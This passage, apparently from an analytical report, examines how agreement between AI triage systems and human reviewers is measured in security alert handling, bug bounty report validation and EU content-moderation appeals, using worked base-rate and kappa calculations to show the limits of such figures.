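Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates these tasks. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third makes the decision. The system may dismiss an alert only if it finds positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. With the same underlying model, it missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

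The result supports Nitu's rule that a dismissal needs evidence too, but it gives less support to the idea that debate between agents finds the attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone found 50 of the 54 attacks, as many as the full system. Adding the challenger and judge reduced false alarms from five to one. The system seems to have found attacks mainly because of its better search, with the debate mainly helping to clear innocent activity.

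These scores may also carry over poorly to a real SOC, because two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have found more attacks than the new system did, with no false alarms. A real SOC could not rely on that approach, since ordinary visitors also cause web errors. The system missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights, but these are too few to support a conclusion. In a second simulated network with more varied attacks, it found 19 of 20.

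### Missed attacks with the evidence in view

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes simulated two-day runs in which a language model received alerts with their evidence and decided which ones an analyst should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts for which the evidence it received included part of an attack.

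These runs included legitimate surprises such as a reorganization, a holiday and the launch of a new service, which may explain some of the difference from SIABench, where models missed few attacks. A model can attribute a burst of unusual logins to a reorganization even when an attack caused it. Supplying context greatly improved agreement at Elastic, but the context that helps a model recognize harmless activity can also lead it to classify an attack as harmless.

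The experiment also counted missed attacks separately from missed alerts. A single attack can trigger several alerts, and analysts can still find it if one of them stays open. Before the model filtered the queue, 39 attacks had at least one alert. Afterwards, 12 to 17 of those attacks had none left in the queue, so analysts working from it would have had no chance to disagree with the model.

### When the analysts are wrong

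Most measurements in live SOCs treat analysts' verdicts as correct, so analysts' mistakes affect the score. Wei and colleagues, for instance, scored AI agents against the outcomes that analysts had recorded in several thousand investigations from working SOCs. Their team of agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent that used the same tools. Strictly, both rates measure disagreement with the analysts' decisions. The paper also computes the rate on alerts that the AI judged not worth acting on, where a wrong verdict would normally be a missed threat, so it is unclear which kind of error became rarer.

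*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learns directly from analysts at Sophos, a security company that monitors other organizations' networks. The system is a statistical classifier and does not use a language model. It predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation, mainly from how often analysts recently investigated alerts of the same type or involving the same user or device. If the predicted probability is low enough, the system closes the alert.

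Over six months, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. To check its decisions, Sophos gives analysts a sample of every type of alert that AACT would have closed. Turcotte and colleagues calculate a false-negative rate of 1.36% from these checks, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In nearly all of those cases, the same incident set off another alert that the system kept open.

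In two cases the system missed the incident completely because analysts had mislabeled alerts. It was designed to follow the analysts' decisions, so it repeated their mistake. A dashboard comparing its verdicts with theirs would probably have shown agreement. The errors came to light because somebody reported them afterwards.

Customers report most mislabeled alerts, and Sophos corrects the labels before retraining the classifier. But the live system also uses new decisions within five minutes, so an error can spread before anyone notices. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to labels on which several analysts agree. They also say that people mislabel more alerts as the queue grows, which is an argument for letting the machine close some alerts despite its errors.

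Correct labels would not solve the whole problem. In a separate test, the researchers trained AACT on simulated attacks with labels taken from the attack records, and it still missed 9% of the malicious alerts. This test drew on the same family of simulated networks as ALERT-BENCH. A crude method that considered only how often each type of alert had been malicious missed 12%, which strengthens the suspicion that the type of alert largely predicts whether it is malicious in this data.

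### How often would two analysts agree?

It is hard to judge how often a machine and an analyst should agree without knowing how often two analysts agree. Neither the university study nor Elastic's dashboard measures this, because the study compares each assistant draft with a single final report, and the dashboard compares the AI's verdict with one closing reason per case. If analysts often disagree with each other, as Chen and colleagues expect when analysts have different standards, some disagreement with a machine is unavoidable.

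A simple calculation shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose that every alert is either malicious or benign, that each analyst is right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Two analysts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Suppose two analysts each classify alerts as malicious or benign, are right 95% of the time, and make errors independently. They would agree on 90.5% of alerts. A system that was always right would agree with either analyst on 95%, while a system that copied one analyst would agree with that analyst on 100%. Measured by agreement with that analyst, the copy would score higher than the perfect system despite being wrong on 5% of alerts.

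Under these assumptions, a machine that agrees with analysts 92% of the time could be slightly more accurate than they are. It could also be less accurate but share some of their errors, which is plausible when it has access to their past decisions or they see its verdict. Real analysts' errors are probably not independent of each other either, because people who train together and read the same notes are likely to overlook the same things. Even high agreement between two analysts would therefore not prove that they were right.

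Sophos sends people a sample of the alerts that its system would close, and this sample could supply the missing number. If two analysts judged each alert without seeing the other's verdict or the machine's, the company could compare how often people disagree with each other with how often they disagree with the machine. A more thorough investigation of the alerts on which the three verdicts did not all agree would give some idea of who was right. It would miss errors that all three shared, so the sample would also need some alerts from staged attacks, where the correct verdict is known.

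## Bug bounty reports: disagreement that can be tested by reproduction

A bug report usually contains instructions for testing it. If a researcher writes that a certain request crashes a server, a triager who doubts it can send the request to a test server and see what happens. A SOC analyst can rarely do this, because nobody can rerun a past login. Even so, most figures on how well AI sorts bug reports measure its agreement with earlier decisions by human reviewers, who also make mistakes.

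### How Elastic arrived at 85%

Elastic started with 3,317 reports that its analysts had accepted, rejected or closed as "informative", meaning useful but requiring no security fix. The team ran its AI analysis on 300 of them, read every case where the AI's recommendation differed from the analyst's decision, and wrote rules to correct the patterns it found. Under one rule, it is a flaw if an ordinary user gets past a permission limit in Kibana, Elastic's dashboard software, but not if an administrator uses access that comes with the role.

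Five rounds of this raised agreement on the sample from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Precision is presumably the share of reports accepted by the AI that analysts had also accepted. If so, analysts had rejected nearly a third of the reports the AI accepted after the fifth round.

Elastic gives no recall figure, although rejecting a valid report is the more dangerous error. A rough estimate can assume that the AI accepted 30 of every 100 reports in the sample, which would fit the 70% it now rejects at the analysis stage. About 20 of those would match the analysts' decisions and 10 would not. At 84% agreement there are 16 mismatches, so the other six must be reports that analysts accepted and the AI rejected. The analysts would then have accepted 26 reports, and the AI would have missed nearly a quarter of them. Rejecting every report would have matched the analysts 74% of the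 time. Kappa between the AI and the analysts would be about 0.6.

When the team ran the analysis on the whole collection, it found problems that had not shown up in the sample. The AI accepted too many reports of injection flaws and was too strict with reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. Elastic revised the rules again and added examples from past reports. The most helpful change was giving the AI the historical acceptance rate for each type of flaw, which ranges from under 10% to more than 50%. The university's assistant lacked the same sort of information about student tunnels. However, a valid report of a rarely accepted type now needs stronger evidence, even if the rate is low partly because analysts used to reject such reports wrongly.

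The 85% figure comes from 764 reports with known outcomes. Elastic does not say whether it kept those reports out of the calibration. If it adjusted the rules to fit them, the figure overstates how well the AI would do on new reports. The live queue also differs from the historical one, because HackerOne's AI now filters reports before Elastic's system receives them, and AI tools write many more of the reports.

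When Elastic published these results on August 4, 2026, it had been running the system on new reports for several weeks, and it promised detailed production figures once it had enough data. It seems not to have published any by early December. Production figures will have their own weakness, because the engineers will have read the AI's analysis before deciding, whereas the analysts who handled the old reports presumably decided without it.

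Elastic writes that the AI handles most reports, while the remaining 15%, the ambiguous cases, go straight to people. But nobody can tell which reports belong in that 15% until a person has decided them. The system holds a report when its two AI reviews disagree, so it can miss a mistake that both make. In testing, the second review found a problem with the first in roughly 15% of cases, such as an inflated severity score or a product rule the first had failed to apply. These aren't necessarily the same reports as the 15% that Elastic calls ambiguous.

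### GPT-5 on disclosed reports

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 a harder task than Elastic gave its AI. The prompt contained the text of a report and an instruction to answer "valid" or "invalid", with nothing about the product or the program's rules. The published rates for the 1,989 test reports imply roughly these counts:

| Recorded outcome | GPT-5 answered valid | GPT-5 answered invalid | Total |
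|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,559 | 150 | 1,709 |
| Invalid | 203 | 77 | 280 |
| Total | 1,762 | 227 | 1,989 |

GPT-5 matched the recorded outcome on 1,636 reports (82.2%), 73 fewer than a program that accepted every report would have matched. Chance agreement is 0.859 × 0.886 + 0.141 × 0.114, or about 0.777, so kappa is (0.822 − 0.777) / (1 − 0.777), or about 0.2.

Publicly disclosed reports are a poor sample of the reports a bug bounty program receives. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, nobody can publish a duplicate, and publishing a report marked informative requires both the reporter and the program to agree. Neither has much reason to publicize a worthless report. In *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer program curl, counted seven new security reports to the project that week and confirmed one of them.

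The share of invalid reports in an inbox affects how often GPT-5's rejections would be right. In the test set, only about a third of the reports it called invalid were actually invalid (77 of 227). If it recognized valid and invalid reports at the same rates in an inbox of 1,000 reports, 700 of them invalid, it would reject 193 invalid reports and 26 valid ones, so 88% of its rejections would be right. But it would also pass the other 507 invalid reports on to the reviewers, so it would save them little work.

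Zheng and colleagues then tried to give GPT-5 the knowledge that reviewers have, using only reports about information disclosure. Giving it a list of the assets each program covers made it less accurate. Giving it three similar past reports, including the reason for any rejection, raised the share of invalid reports it recognized from 29% to 86% and its overall agreement with reviewers from 78% to 88.5%. The published rates imply that kappa rose from about 0.17 to 0.63, close to the estimate for Elastic. Some of the gain may come from near-copies of the new reports, since in one case the system retrieved a report that the new one cited.

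The paper dates from November 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5. Nobody seems to have repeated the validity test on a newer model. Better reasoning would probably help with reports that are technically wrong. It would help less with cases like the report of a real leak of file paths on a site that the program did not cover. The reviewer closed that report as informative, but a model could not have inferred that decision from the report's text.

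### The reporter's reputation

Zheng and colleagues compared near-identical reports that had different outcomes, matching 259 pairs by type of weakness and a numerical measure of text similarity. The reporter with the higher HackerOne reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs and the worse outcome in 66. The other 38 pairs were ties. Excluding ties, the higher-reputation reporter did better 70% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if reputation and outcome were unrelated.

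Reviewers' favoritism may explain only part of this sizable gap. HackerOne adds seven points to a researcher's reputation for a resolved report and subtracts ten for spam, so the outcome also affects the score. Nearly identical reports can also describe flaws of different importance. In the paper's main example, two researchers each reported that a site was open to clickjacking, in which an attacker tricks a user into clicking something hidden. A business software company fixed the flaw reported by a researcher with a reputation of 8,342. Kubernetes, an open-source project, closed the report from a researcher with a reputation of 44 because a click on its site could not change anything sensitive, which is a good reason to close such a report from any researcher.

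A second comparison used reports that a smaller trained model had classified as invalid. Reviewers had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation reporters. Reputation may have influenced the reviewers, or experienced researchers may have sent better reports whose merits the model missed. An experiment that showed reviewers the same report under different names would separate these explanations, but this study could not do that.

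### How a report's wording misleads people and models

The researcher who reports a flaw also describes it, and usually earns more if the program rates it as severe. Elastic blames researchers' framing for errors by both people and AI. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of its system repeated the researcher's language without checking it. The second AI review now checks for copied wording and for severity scores that match the researcher's.

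In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight models score the severity of 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and compared the results with the scores that vendors and researchers had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt got the severity level right for 49.6% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

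One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and its author added that the attacker could then plant a remote access tool. The agreed score included no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself revealed no confidential data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high, because it scored what the attacker might do next.

Most of these models were old by October 2026, but Feng and colleagues also tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports. One concerned a website that let users change their account's email address without entering a password. Claude scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10 on the grounds that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the researcher had not claimed. After the team rearranged the report to separate the researcher's observations from their claims, the score fell to 4.2.

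The human scores differed by more than that. The agreed score on Huntr was 8.1 (high), which took the account takeover into account, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave the same flaw 3.5 (low). The two published scores differed on three of the four reports. Any measure of how often AI agrees with human severity scores therefore depends heavily on whose scores are used.

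Reviewers have also relied on good writing as a sign of a sound report. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), clear prose and structure often accompanied careful analysis, but anyone can now produce both with a language model. In *On AI Slop vs OSS Security*, devansh, a HackerOne team lead, describes almost having an instinct for telling a valid report from a worthless one just by looking at it. If that instinct depends on the prose, it will have become less reliable.

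In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 ordinary bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Language models labeled the reports, and people settled the cases where two models disagreed. About half of the 3,000 reports that involved AI contained nearly all the information a maintainer needs, compared with a third of the others. The gap shrank to nine percentage points when the researchers compared reports submitted to the same project in the same quarter. Yet maintainers did not confirm the AI-involved reports significantly more often. Across the whole collection, complete reports were still more likely to be valid, so thoroughness is weak evidence that a report is valid.

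### What reproduction can settle

A successful reproduction doesn't depend on who the researcher is or how well they write. Elastic's system installs a fresh copy of the affected products and runs the researcher's steps in a container with no internet access and a five-minute limit. A language model interprets the output and can misread it, but an engineer can look at the same output.

Elastic gives two figures for how often it tries to reproduce reported findings. The figure in its cost table is about 30% of all reports. The figure in its text is about 40% of the reports that pass analysis, which would be only 12% of all reports if 70% fail analysis. The attempts confirm about half of the findings they test.

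Some of the other half are valid. Suppose that 60 of every 100 reports tested describe real flaws and that the sandbox reproduces 50 of those and none of the rest. Elastic would see the same success rate, but 10 of the 50 reports that failed to reproduce would describe real flaws. Elastic's system cannot yet automatically reproduce complex attacks that need a browser. This could affect reports of cross-site scripting, the same category in which its AI rejected too many valid reports.

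An attempt to reproduce a vulnerability may fail because of the test setup, even if the vulnerability is real. The security researcher Joshua Rogers submitted a report through Bugcrowd, and a triager closed it before it reached the affected company, saying they could not reproduce the vulnerability. Rogers thinks the obstacle was the installation, which required a user directory and a database before the test could begin.

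Reports often lack the information needed to attempt a reproduction. *Ulysses* (2026), which introduces a tool for building exploits automatically, estimates from a sample that roughly half of published advisories lack proof that the flaw can be exploited, even though someone had already accepted those flaws. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) cites studies in which even professional security teams struggled to reproduce disclosed flaws because the reports left out necessary information.

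AI can write the missing demonstration, with mixed results. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the demonstrations that Liu and colleagues could identify as AI-made, compared with 5.1% of others, though the sample was small. But reports had more than twice the odds of being valid when the reporter had used AI for reproduction and testing, after adjustment for the project and the type of discovery. Using AI to write the report made no significant difference. Reporters who test their findings may also be more careful in other ways, which may explain part of the higher odds.

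Reproducing an attack does not always settle how a report should be judged. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe overwhelming a server by sending it thousands of requests at once. Anyone can do this, and it works, but Elastic's policy excludes it. Other demonstrations rely on conditions the researcher arranged. If an attack only works after an earlier break-in, defnull, in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, advises maintainers to reassess its severity with the break-in left out, because the break-in may be worse than the reported flaw.

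Much of curl's disagreement with an AI scanner was about how to classify real bugs. The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl's code. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the project confirmed five and judged 36 to be "just bugs". Three others were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner had therefore found a real defect in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Reproduction could establish the first number, but the second depends on where the project draws the line between a bug and a vulnerability, and Stenberg says that curl has become somewhat stricter.

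A reviewer can change their mind about whether a flaw is a vulnerability. *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026 recounts that Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability one Friday in April, then withdrew the confirmation after deciding that it was "just a bug". An AI system that had called the flaw a vulnerability would have agreed with Stenberg at first and disagreed later, on the same evidence.

### Valid reports that reviewers rejected

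The clearest documented mistake concerns Steam, the game store owned by Valve. In 2019, Vasily Kravets reported through HackerOne that an attacker with limited access to a Windows computer could use Steam to gain full control of it. One HackerOne employee rejected the report, a second reproduced the attack and passed it to Valve, and a third rejected it again as out of scope. Kravets published the flaw, and Valve stopped accepting his reports.

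PC Gamer's *Valve admits it mistakenly dismissed Steam security flaw* reports that after Kravets published a second flaw, Valve fixed both and called the rejection a mistake. Valve told The Register (2019) that its rules were meant to exclude only cases in which Steam launches malware already on the computer, and that triagers had read them too broadly. It then rewrote the rules. Reproducing the attack had shown that it worked, but the reviewers disagreed about what the rules covered.

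A 2026 dispute is less clear. In March, Justin O'Leary told Microsoft that someone with a low-level Azure backup role could become administrator of a customer's cluster. Microsoft rejected the report on April 13, arguing that the attacker would already need administrator access. Three days later, the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle disclosures, independently validated the flaw, according to *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*. The center later closed its case because the rules for official vulnerability numbers give Microsoft the final say about its own products.

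Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* reports O'Leary's claim that Microsoft has since quietly changed how the service behaves. A test could show whether the attack needs prior administrator access. Two expert reviewers disagreed on this, and the one with authority over the record made the decision.

People also wrongly dismiss machine findings. In an entry in the vulnerability database GCVE, a researcher describes rechecking AI findings they had dismissed as false positives and discovering a real flaw through one of them. An agreement rate would have counted the original dismissal against the AI.

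Nobody publishes a count of wrongly closed reports, but GitLab, which makes software for developers, has a procedure for them. According to its *HackerOne Process*, if a new report shows that an earlier one should have stayed open, GitLab reopens the earlier report and pays the second researcher for pointing out the mistake. The payment is $100 for a low-severity flaw and the usual initial bounty for a more serious one, which gives researchers a reason to report a flaw that looks like a duplicate.

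On the bug bounty platform HackenProof, researchers can't have the bounty on an informative report reconsidered more than three months after the report closes (*Policy on Re-Evaluation of Closed Reports*). A program with such a limit will record fewer overturned decisions, even if its reviewers make just as many mistakes.

### Reviewing under pressure

Reviewers made these decisions with less and less time for each report. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes projects that receive hundreds of reports at once, each of which may take a volunteer two to eight hours to check. Among larger companies, Apple capped the number of open reports in its bounty program (Ticong, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, 2026), and Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to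 freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

A cap on reports can delay a valid one before anyone judges it. According to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), researchers at Bynario say that Apple's policy held up dozens of their reports, including one of a working attack on macOS. Such a delay would not appear as an error in a record of verdicts.

The quality of reports has also changed, which makes past acceptance rates a poor guide. Liu and colleagues note that curl was confirming fewer than 5% of reports as vulnerabilities when it ended its paid bounty in January 2026, and about 16% by April. Ending the payments may have driven away some of the weakest reporters, and AI tools were improving at the same time. A reviewer or model still using a 2025 estimate of one valid report in 20 would have underestimated how many reports were valid a few months later. Elastic's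 acceptance rates for each type of flaw could go out of date in the same way.

### Proof for a rejection

Under pressure, it is easy to treat "we could not confirm it" as "it is not a vulnerability". Nitu's rule at Splunk guards against this by requiring positive proof for every dismissal, including when the system attributes a problem to the customer's settings. The two AI reviewers that check the code run on different models when Splunk has more than one available, which should make them less likely to share a mistake than two passes of one model.

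The rule would have made a difference to Rogers's report, since a failed installation doesn't prove that a flaw is absent. It might not have helped Kravets's, because the triagers had a written policy that seemed to exclude the attack. A system that accepts a match with the documentation as proof could have made the same mistake, since such proof depends on how well the policy is worded.

Nitu's evidence that the system works comes from hundreds of test runs over two months. Nitu corrected mismatches between the system's verdicts and reviewed outcomes, and by the end the earlier kinds of mismatch had stopped appearing. The post gives no error rate. Splunk also tracks verdicts that people change and cases that they reopen, but a wrong rejection can show up in those records only if somebody looks at the report again.

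Reproduction could provide that second look more cheaply than human review. Elastic spends between $0.80 and $4.90 on each attempt, so testing 100 randomly chosen rejected reports would cost at most $490. If none worked, Elastic could be fairly confident that its sandbox would reproduce fewer than about 3% of all rejected reports. An engineer would have to read any that did work, because some would be attacks that the policy excludes. The test would miss valid reports with incomplete instructions, and a reviewer would have to ask the researcher for the missing details.

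## Content moderation: what appeals and reversals show

Whether a hateful post breaks a rule depends on what the words mean to their audience and how the platform interprets its policy, so nobody can test it the way an engineer tests a bug report. The usual check on a moderation decision is a second decision by someone else. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to this second review and requires platforms to count how often it reverses the original decision. The public record now covers tens of millions of reversals, far more than SOCs or bug bounty programs publish.

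### How users contest a decision

Article 17 of the law's final text (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a platform that removes or hides a post, cuts off payments for it or suspends an account to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must name the law or platform rule at issue and disclose any use of automation. In one statement about a video from May 2026, TikTok wrote that it enforces its rules through a mix of technology and human moderation and had detected this violation by automated means (European Commission, *Statement of reason details*).

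Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, which can reveal missed threats. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". This wording doesn't clearly require a person to judge the post afresh, so a platform could arguably comply by having a reviewer approve a machine's recommendation.

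Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The service costs them little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body's decision is not binding. Users can also go to court at any stage. Most small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

### How often the second decision differs

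According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

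Very few rejected complaints lead to disputes. Platforms rejected about 115 million complaints in roughly two years, so 1,800 disputes in six months is less than one for every 10,000 rejections.

One of the out-of-court bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, publishes more detail. Its staff judge whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes on human rights grounds. They do not rule on whether a post is illegal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 includes these results for cases in which staff saw the content:

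| Decision the user contested | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left up after a report of hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Left up after a report of violence or crime | 183 | 75% |
| Left up after a report of misinformation | 310 | 31% |
| Removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Removed as adult nudity or sexual activity | 229 | 48% |

The rate for hate speech left online ranged from 58% at YouTube and 61% at Facebook to 74% at Instagram and 83% at TikTok.

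The 70% figure does not mean that platforms wrongly reject 70% of hate speech reports. Three civil society organizations brought more than 1,000 of the disputes over posts that platforms had left up, and they won 68% of them. These groups know the rules, and many such organizations choose cases to document a pattern. One of the three, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Most of its disputes concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platform had never assessed. Where the platform had never assessed a post, the Centre had no original decision to disagree with.

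The Centre also decided 7,378 cases, 72% of its total, in the user's favor by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Most of these concerned suspended accounts. In the remaining cases, the Centre overturned 59% of platform decisions. Including the defaults would raise that figure to 88% without adding any evidence about the quality of moderation. The Commission does not say how it handled default decisions when calculating its 52% figure.

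Platforms often leave a post's status unchanged even after the Centre overturns their decision. In the three organizations' disputes, the Centre knows of only a few cases in which platforms acted on its decisions. When a platform grants an internal complaint, by contrast, it changes its own decision.

### What platforms report about their accuracy

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Until recently they did this in whatever form they liked. The first reports on a common template came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compiled the results from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025.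 Four of the entries are:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

By TikTok's own figures, its automated removals had a precision of 97.6%, so 2.4% of them were wrong. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in those six months, 93.8% of them by automation with no prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. A 2.4% error rate would mean that about 2.5 million of the automated removals were wrong.

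TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% on about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The lower figures in the later report don't show that TikTok's moderation got worse, because the later total includes comments for the first time and the new template separates accuracy, precision and recall.

The accuracy column is a poor way to compare platforms because accuracy, like the agreement rate, depends on the base rate. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke the rules, so a system that removed nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its automation missed nearly every violation. That seems unlikely, and the figure may reflect an unusual definition.

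The same calculation for TikTok implies that about 96% of the items broke the rules, but TikTok removes around 0.5% of uploads worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. TikTok therefore seems to have calculated its figures mainly on content it had already identified as violating. Its recall of 93.8% also equals the share of removals that its automation handled alone. If TikTok treated that share as recall, the figure leaves out every harmful post that both its automation and its moderators missed.

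The law allows this variety because it doesn't define accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that a platform could re-review a random sample of its decisions or report the share of decisions that nobody overturned after a complaint. Under the second method, a platform could raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer complaints.

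### Why 97.6% and 30% can both be true

A platform can have a low error rate across all removals and still reverse a high share of those appealed, because users whose posts broke no rule have more reason to appeal. Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 posts, 2,400 of them wrongly. Half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, compared with about 3% of the others, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The first column below shows the result, and the second shows a much less accurate system whose users appeal its mistakes less often.

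| | Accurate system | Less accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Complaints about wrongful removals | 1,200 (50%) | 1,200 (10%) |
| Complaints about correct removals | 2,800 (2.9%) | 2,800 (3.2%) |
| Share of complaints that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | 97.6% | 88% |

Both platforms would report 4,000 complaints and 1,200 reversals. To tell which system was better, a reader would also need to know how many users with a valid complaint never filed it.

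Selection happens again when users go to an out-of-court body. Suppose the reviewers in the first column wrongly reject 100 of the 1,200 valid complaints and make no other errors, so they decide 97.5% of complaints correctly. Suppose also that 60 of those 100 users go to the out-of-court body, along with 55 of the 2,800 users whose posts did break the rules. If the body judged every case correctly, it would overturn 60 of the 115 decisions it reviewed, or 52%.

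Agarwal and colleagues explain that reversals can still establish a minimum number of mistakes. In both columns, the platform has admitted to 1,200 wrongful removals, so at least 1.2% of its removals were wrong. The true rate is twice that in one column and ten times that in the other. When users complain selectively, the minimum can be far below the true rate, but it can't be above it.

In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform promises an error rate of no more than 3%, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes. The platform can make this comparison without drawing a sample or estimating who complains. But the DSA requires platforms to report accuracy after the fact but not to set a target in advance, so outsiders usually have no target to compare the reversals with.

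The same logic gives a minimum for missed violations. If a platform correctly removes a million posts and user reports lead it to another 140,000 that it had wrongly left up, its automated system's recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%. This limit would help check recall figures such as TikTok's, provided the platform counted every removal of violating content in the same category.

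The minimum is valid only if the reversals belong to the removals being counted and the second reviewer applied the same standard to the same evidence. TikTok's worldwide figures show why these conditions matter. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe. The third-quarter rate was 4.4%, based on figures in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Both rates are roughly double the 2.4% error rate that TikTok reported for automated removals in the EU.

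The figures are compatible, since they cover different regions and kinds of content, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter. The worldwide totals also include removals that involved people. Automation made 152.6 million of the fourth-quarter removals. If 2.4% of those were wrong and TikTok reinstated every one, that would be about 3.7 million reinstatements. The other 4.7 million would have to come from the remaining 22.7 million removals, so TikTok would have reversed about a fifth of them.

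That is possible, because human reviewers tend to get the harder cases. The automated error rate may also be higher outside the EU, or TikTok may reinstate some videos for reasons other than a mistaken removal. Separate reinstatement figures for automated and human removals would help distinguish these explanations.

### Whose mistake a reversal corrects

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to report an error rate for automated moderation but not for human moderators. Platforms must also report how many complaints led to a reversal, but not whether a person or a machine made the original decision. The Commission's 30% figure therefore combines at least three situations: a person reversed a machine's removal, a person reversed another person's removal, or a person reversed a colleague who had approved a machine's suggestion. Only the first is clearly a disagreement between a machine and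 a reviewer.

Out-of-court cases are even harder to attribute. If software removes a post, a moderator rejects the complaint and an outside body disagrees, the body's decision counts against both the software and the moderator, although the moderator may have done little more than confirm the software's decision.

Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements of reasons from the second half of 2025 and found the labels unreliable, so researchers cannot depend on them to sort the cases. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labeled no statements as fully automated. X still labeled nearly all its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X typically made them on the day the content appeared.

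The number of decisions is uncertain too. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but its statements in the public database cover only 169 million. Any reversal rate per decision would depend heavily on which total a researcher used.

TikTok's removals are easier to attribute than most. Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that 94.1% of the platform's roughly 104 million EU removals in the first half of 2026 took effect without prior human review. When TikTok reverses one of those removals on complaint, a person has usually overruled a machine. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the region by then, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The remaining moderators therefore matter more for checking the software than for making the first decision.

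A platform may reverse a decision that was correct when it was made. The user may have supplied context that wasn't visible in the post, the policy may have changed, or the platform may have restored the post as a goodwill gesture. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that platforms re-review a sample of successful appeals under the original standard, without telling the reviewers how each appeal ended. The platform could then estimate what share of its reversals corrected mistakes.

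A low number of reversals is not reassuring if complaining is difficult. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta does not give users adequate ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If users give up before filing a complaint, their cases appear in neither the 165 million contested decisions nor the reversals.

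### How often models and moderators disagree

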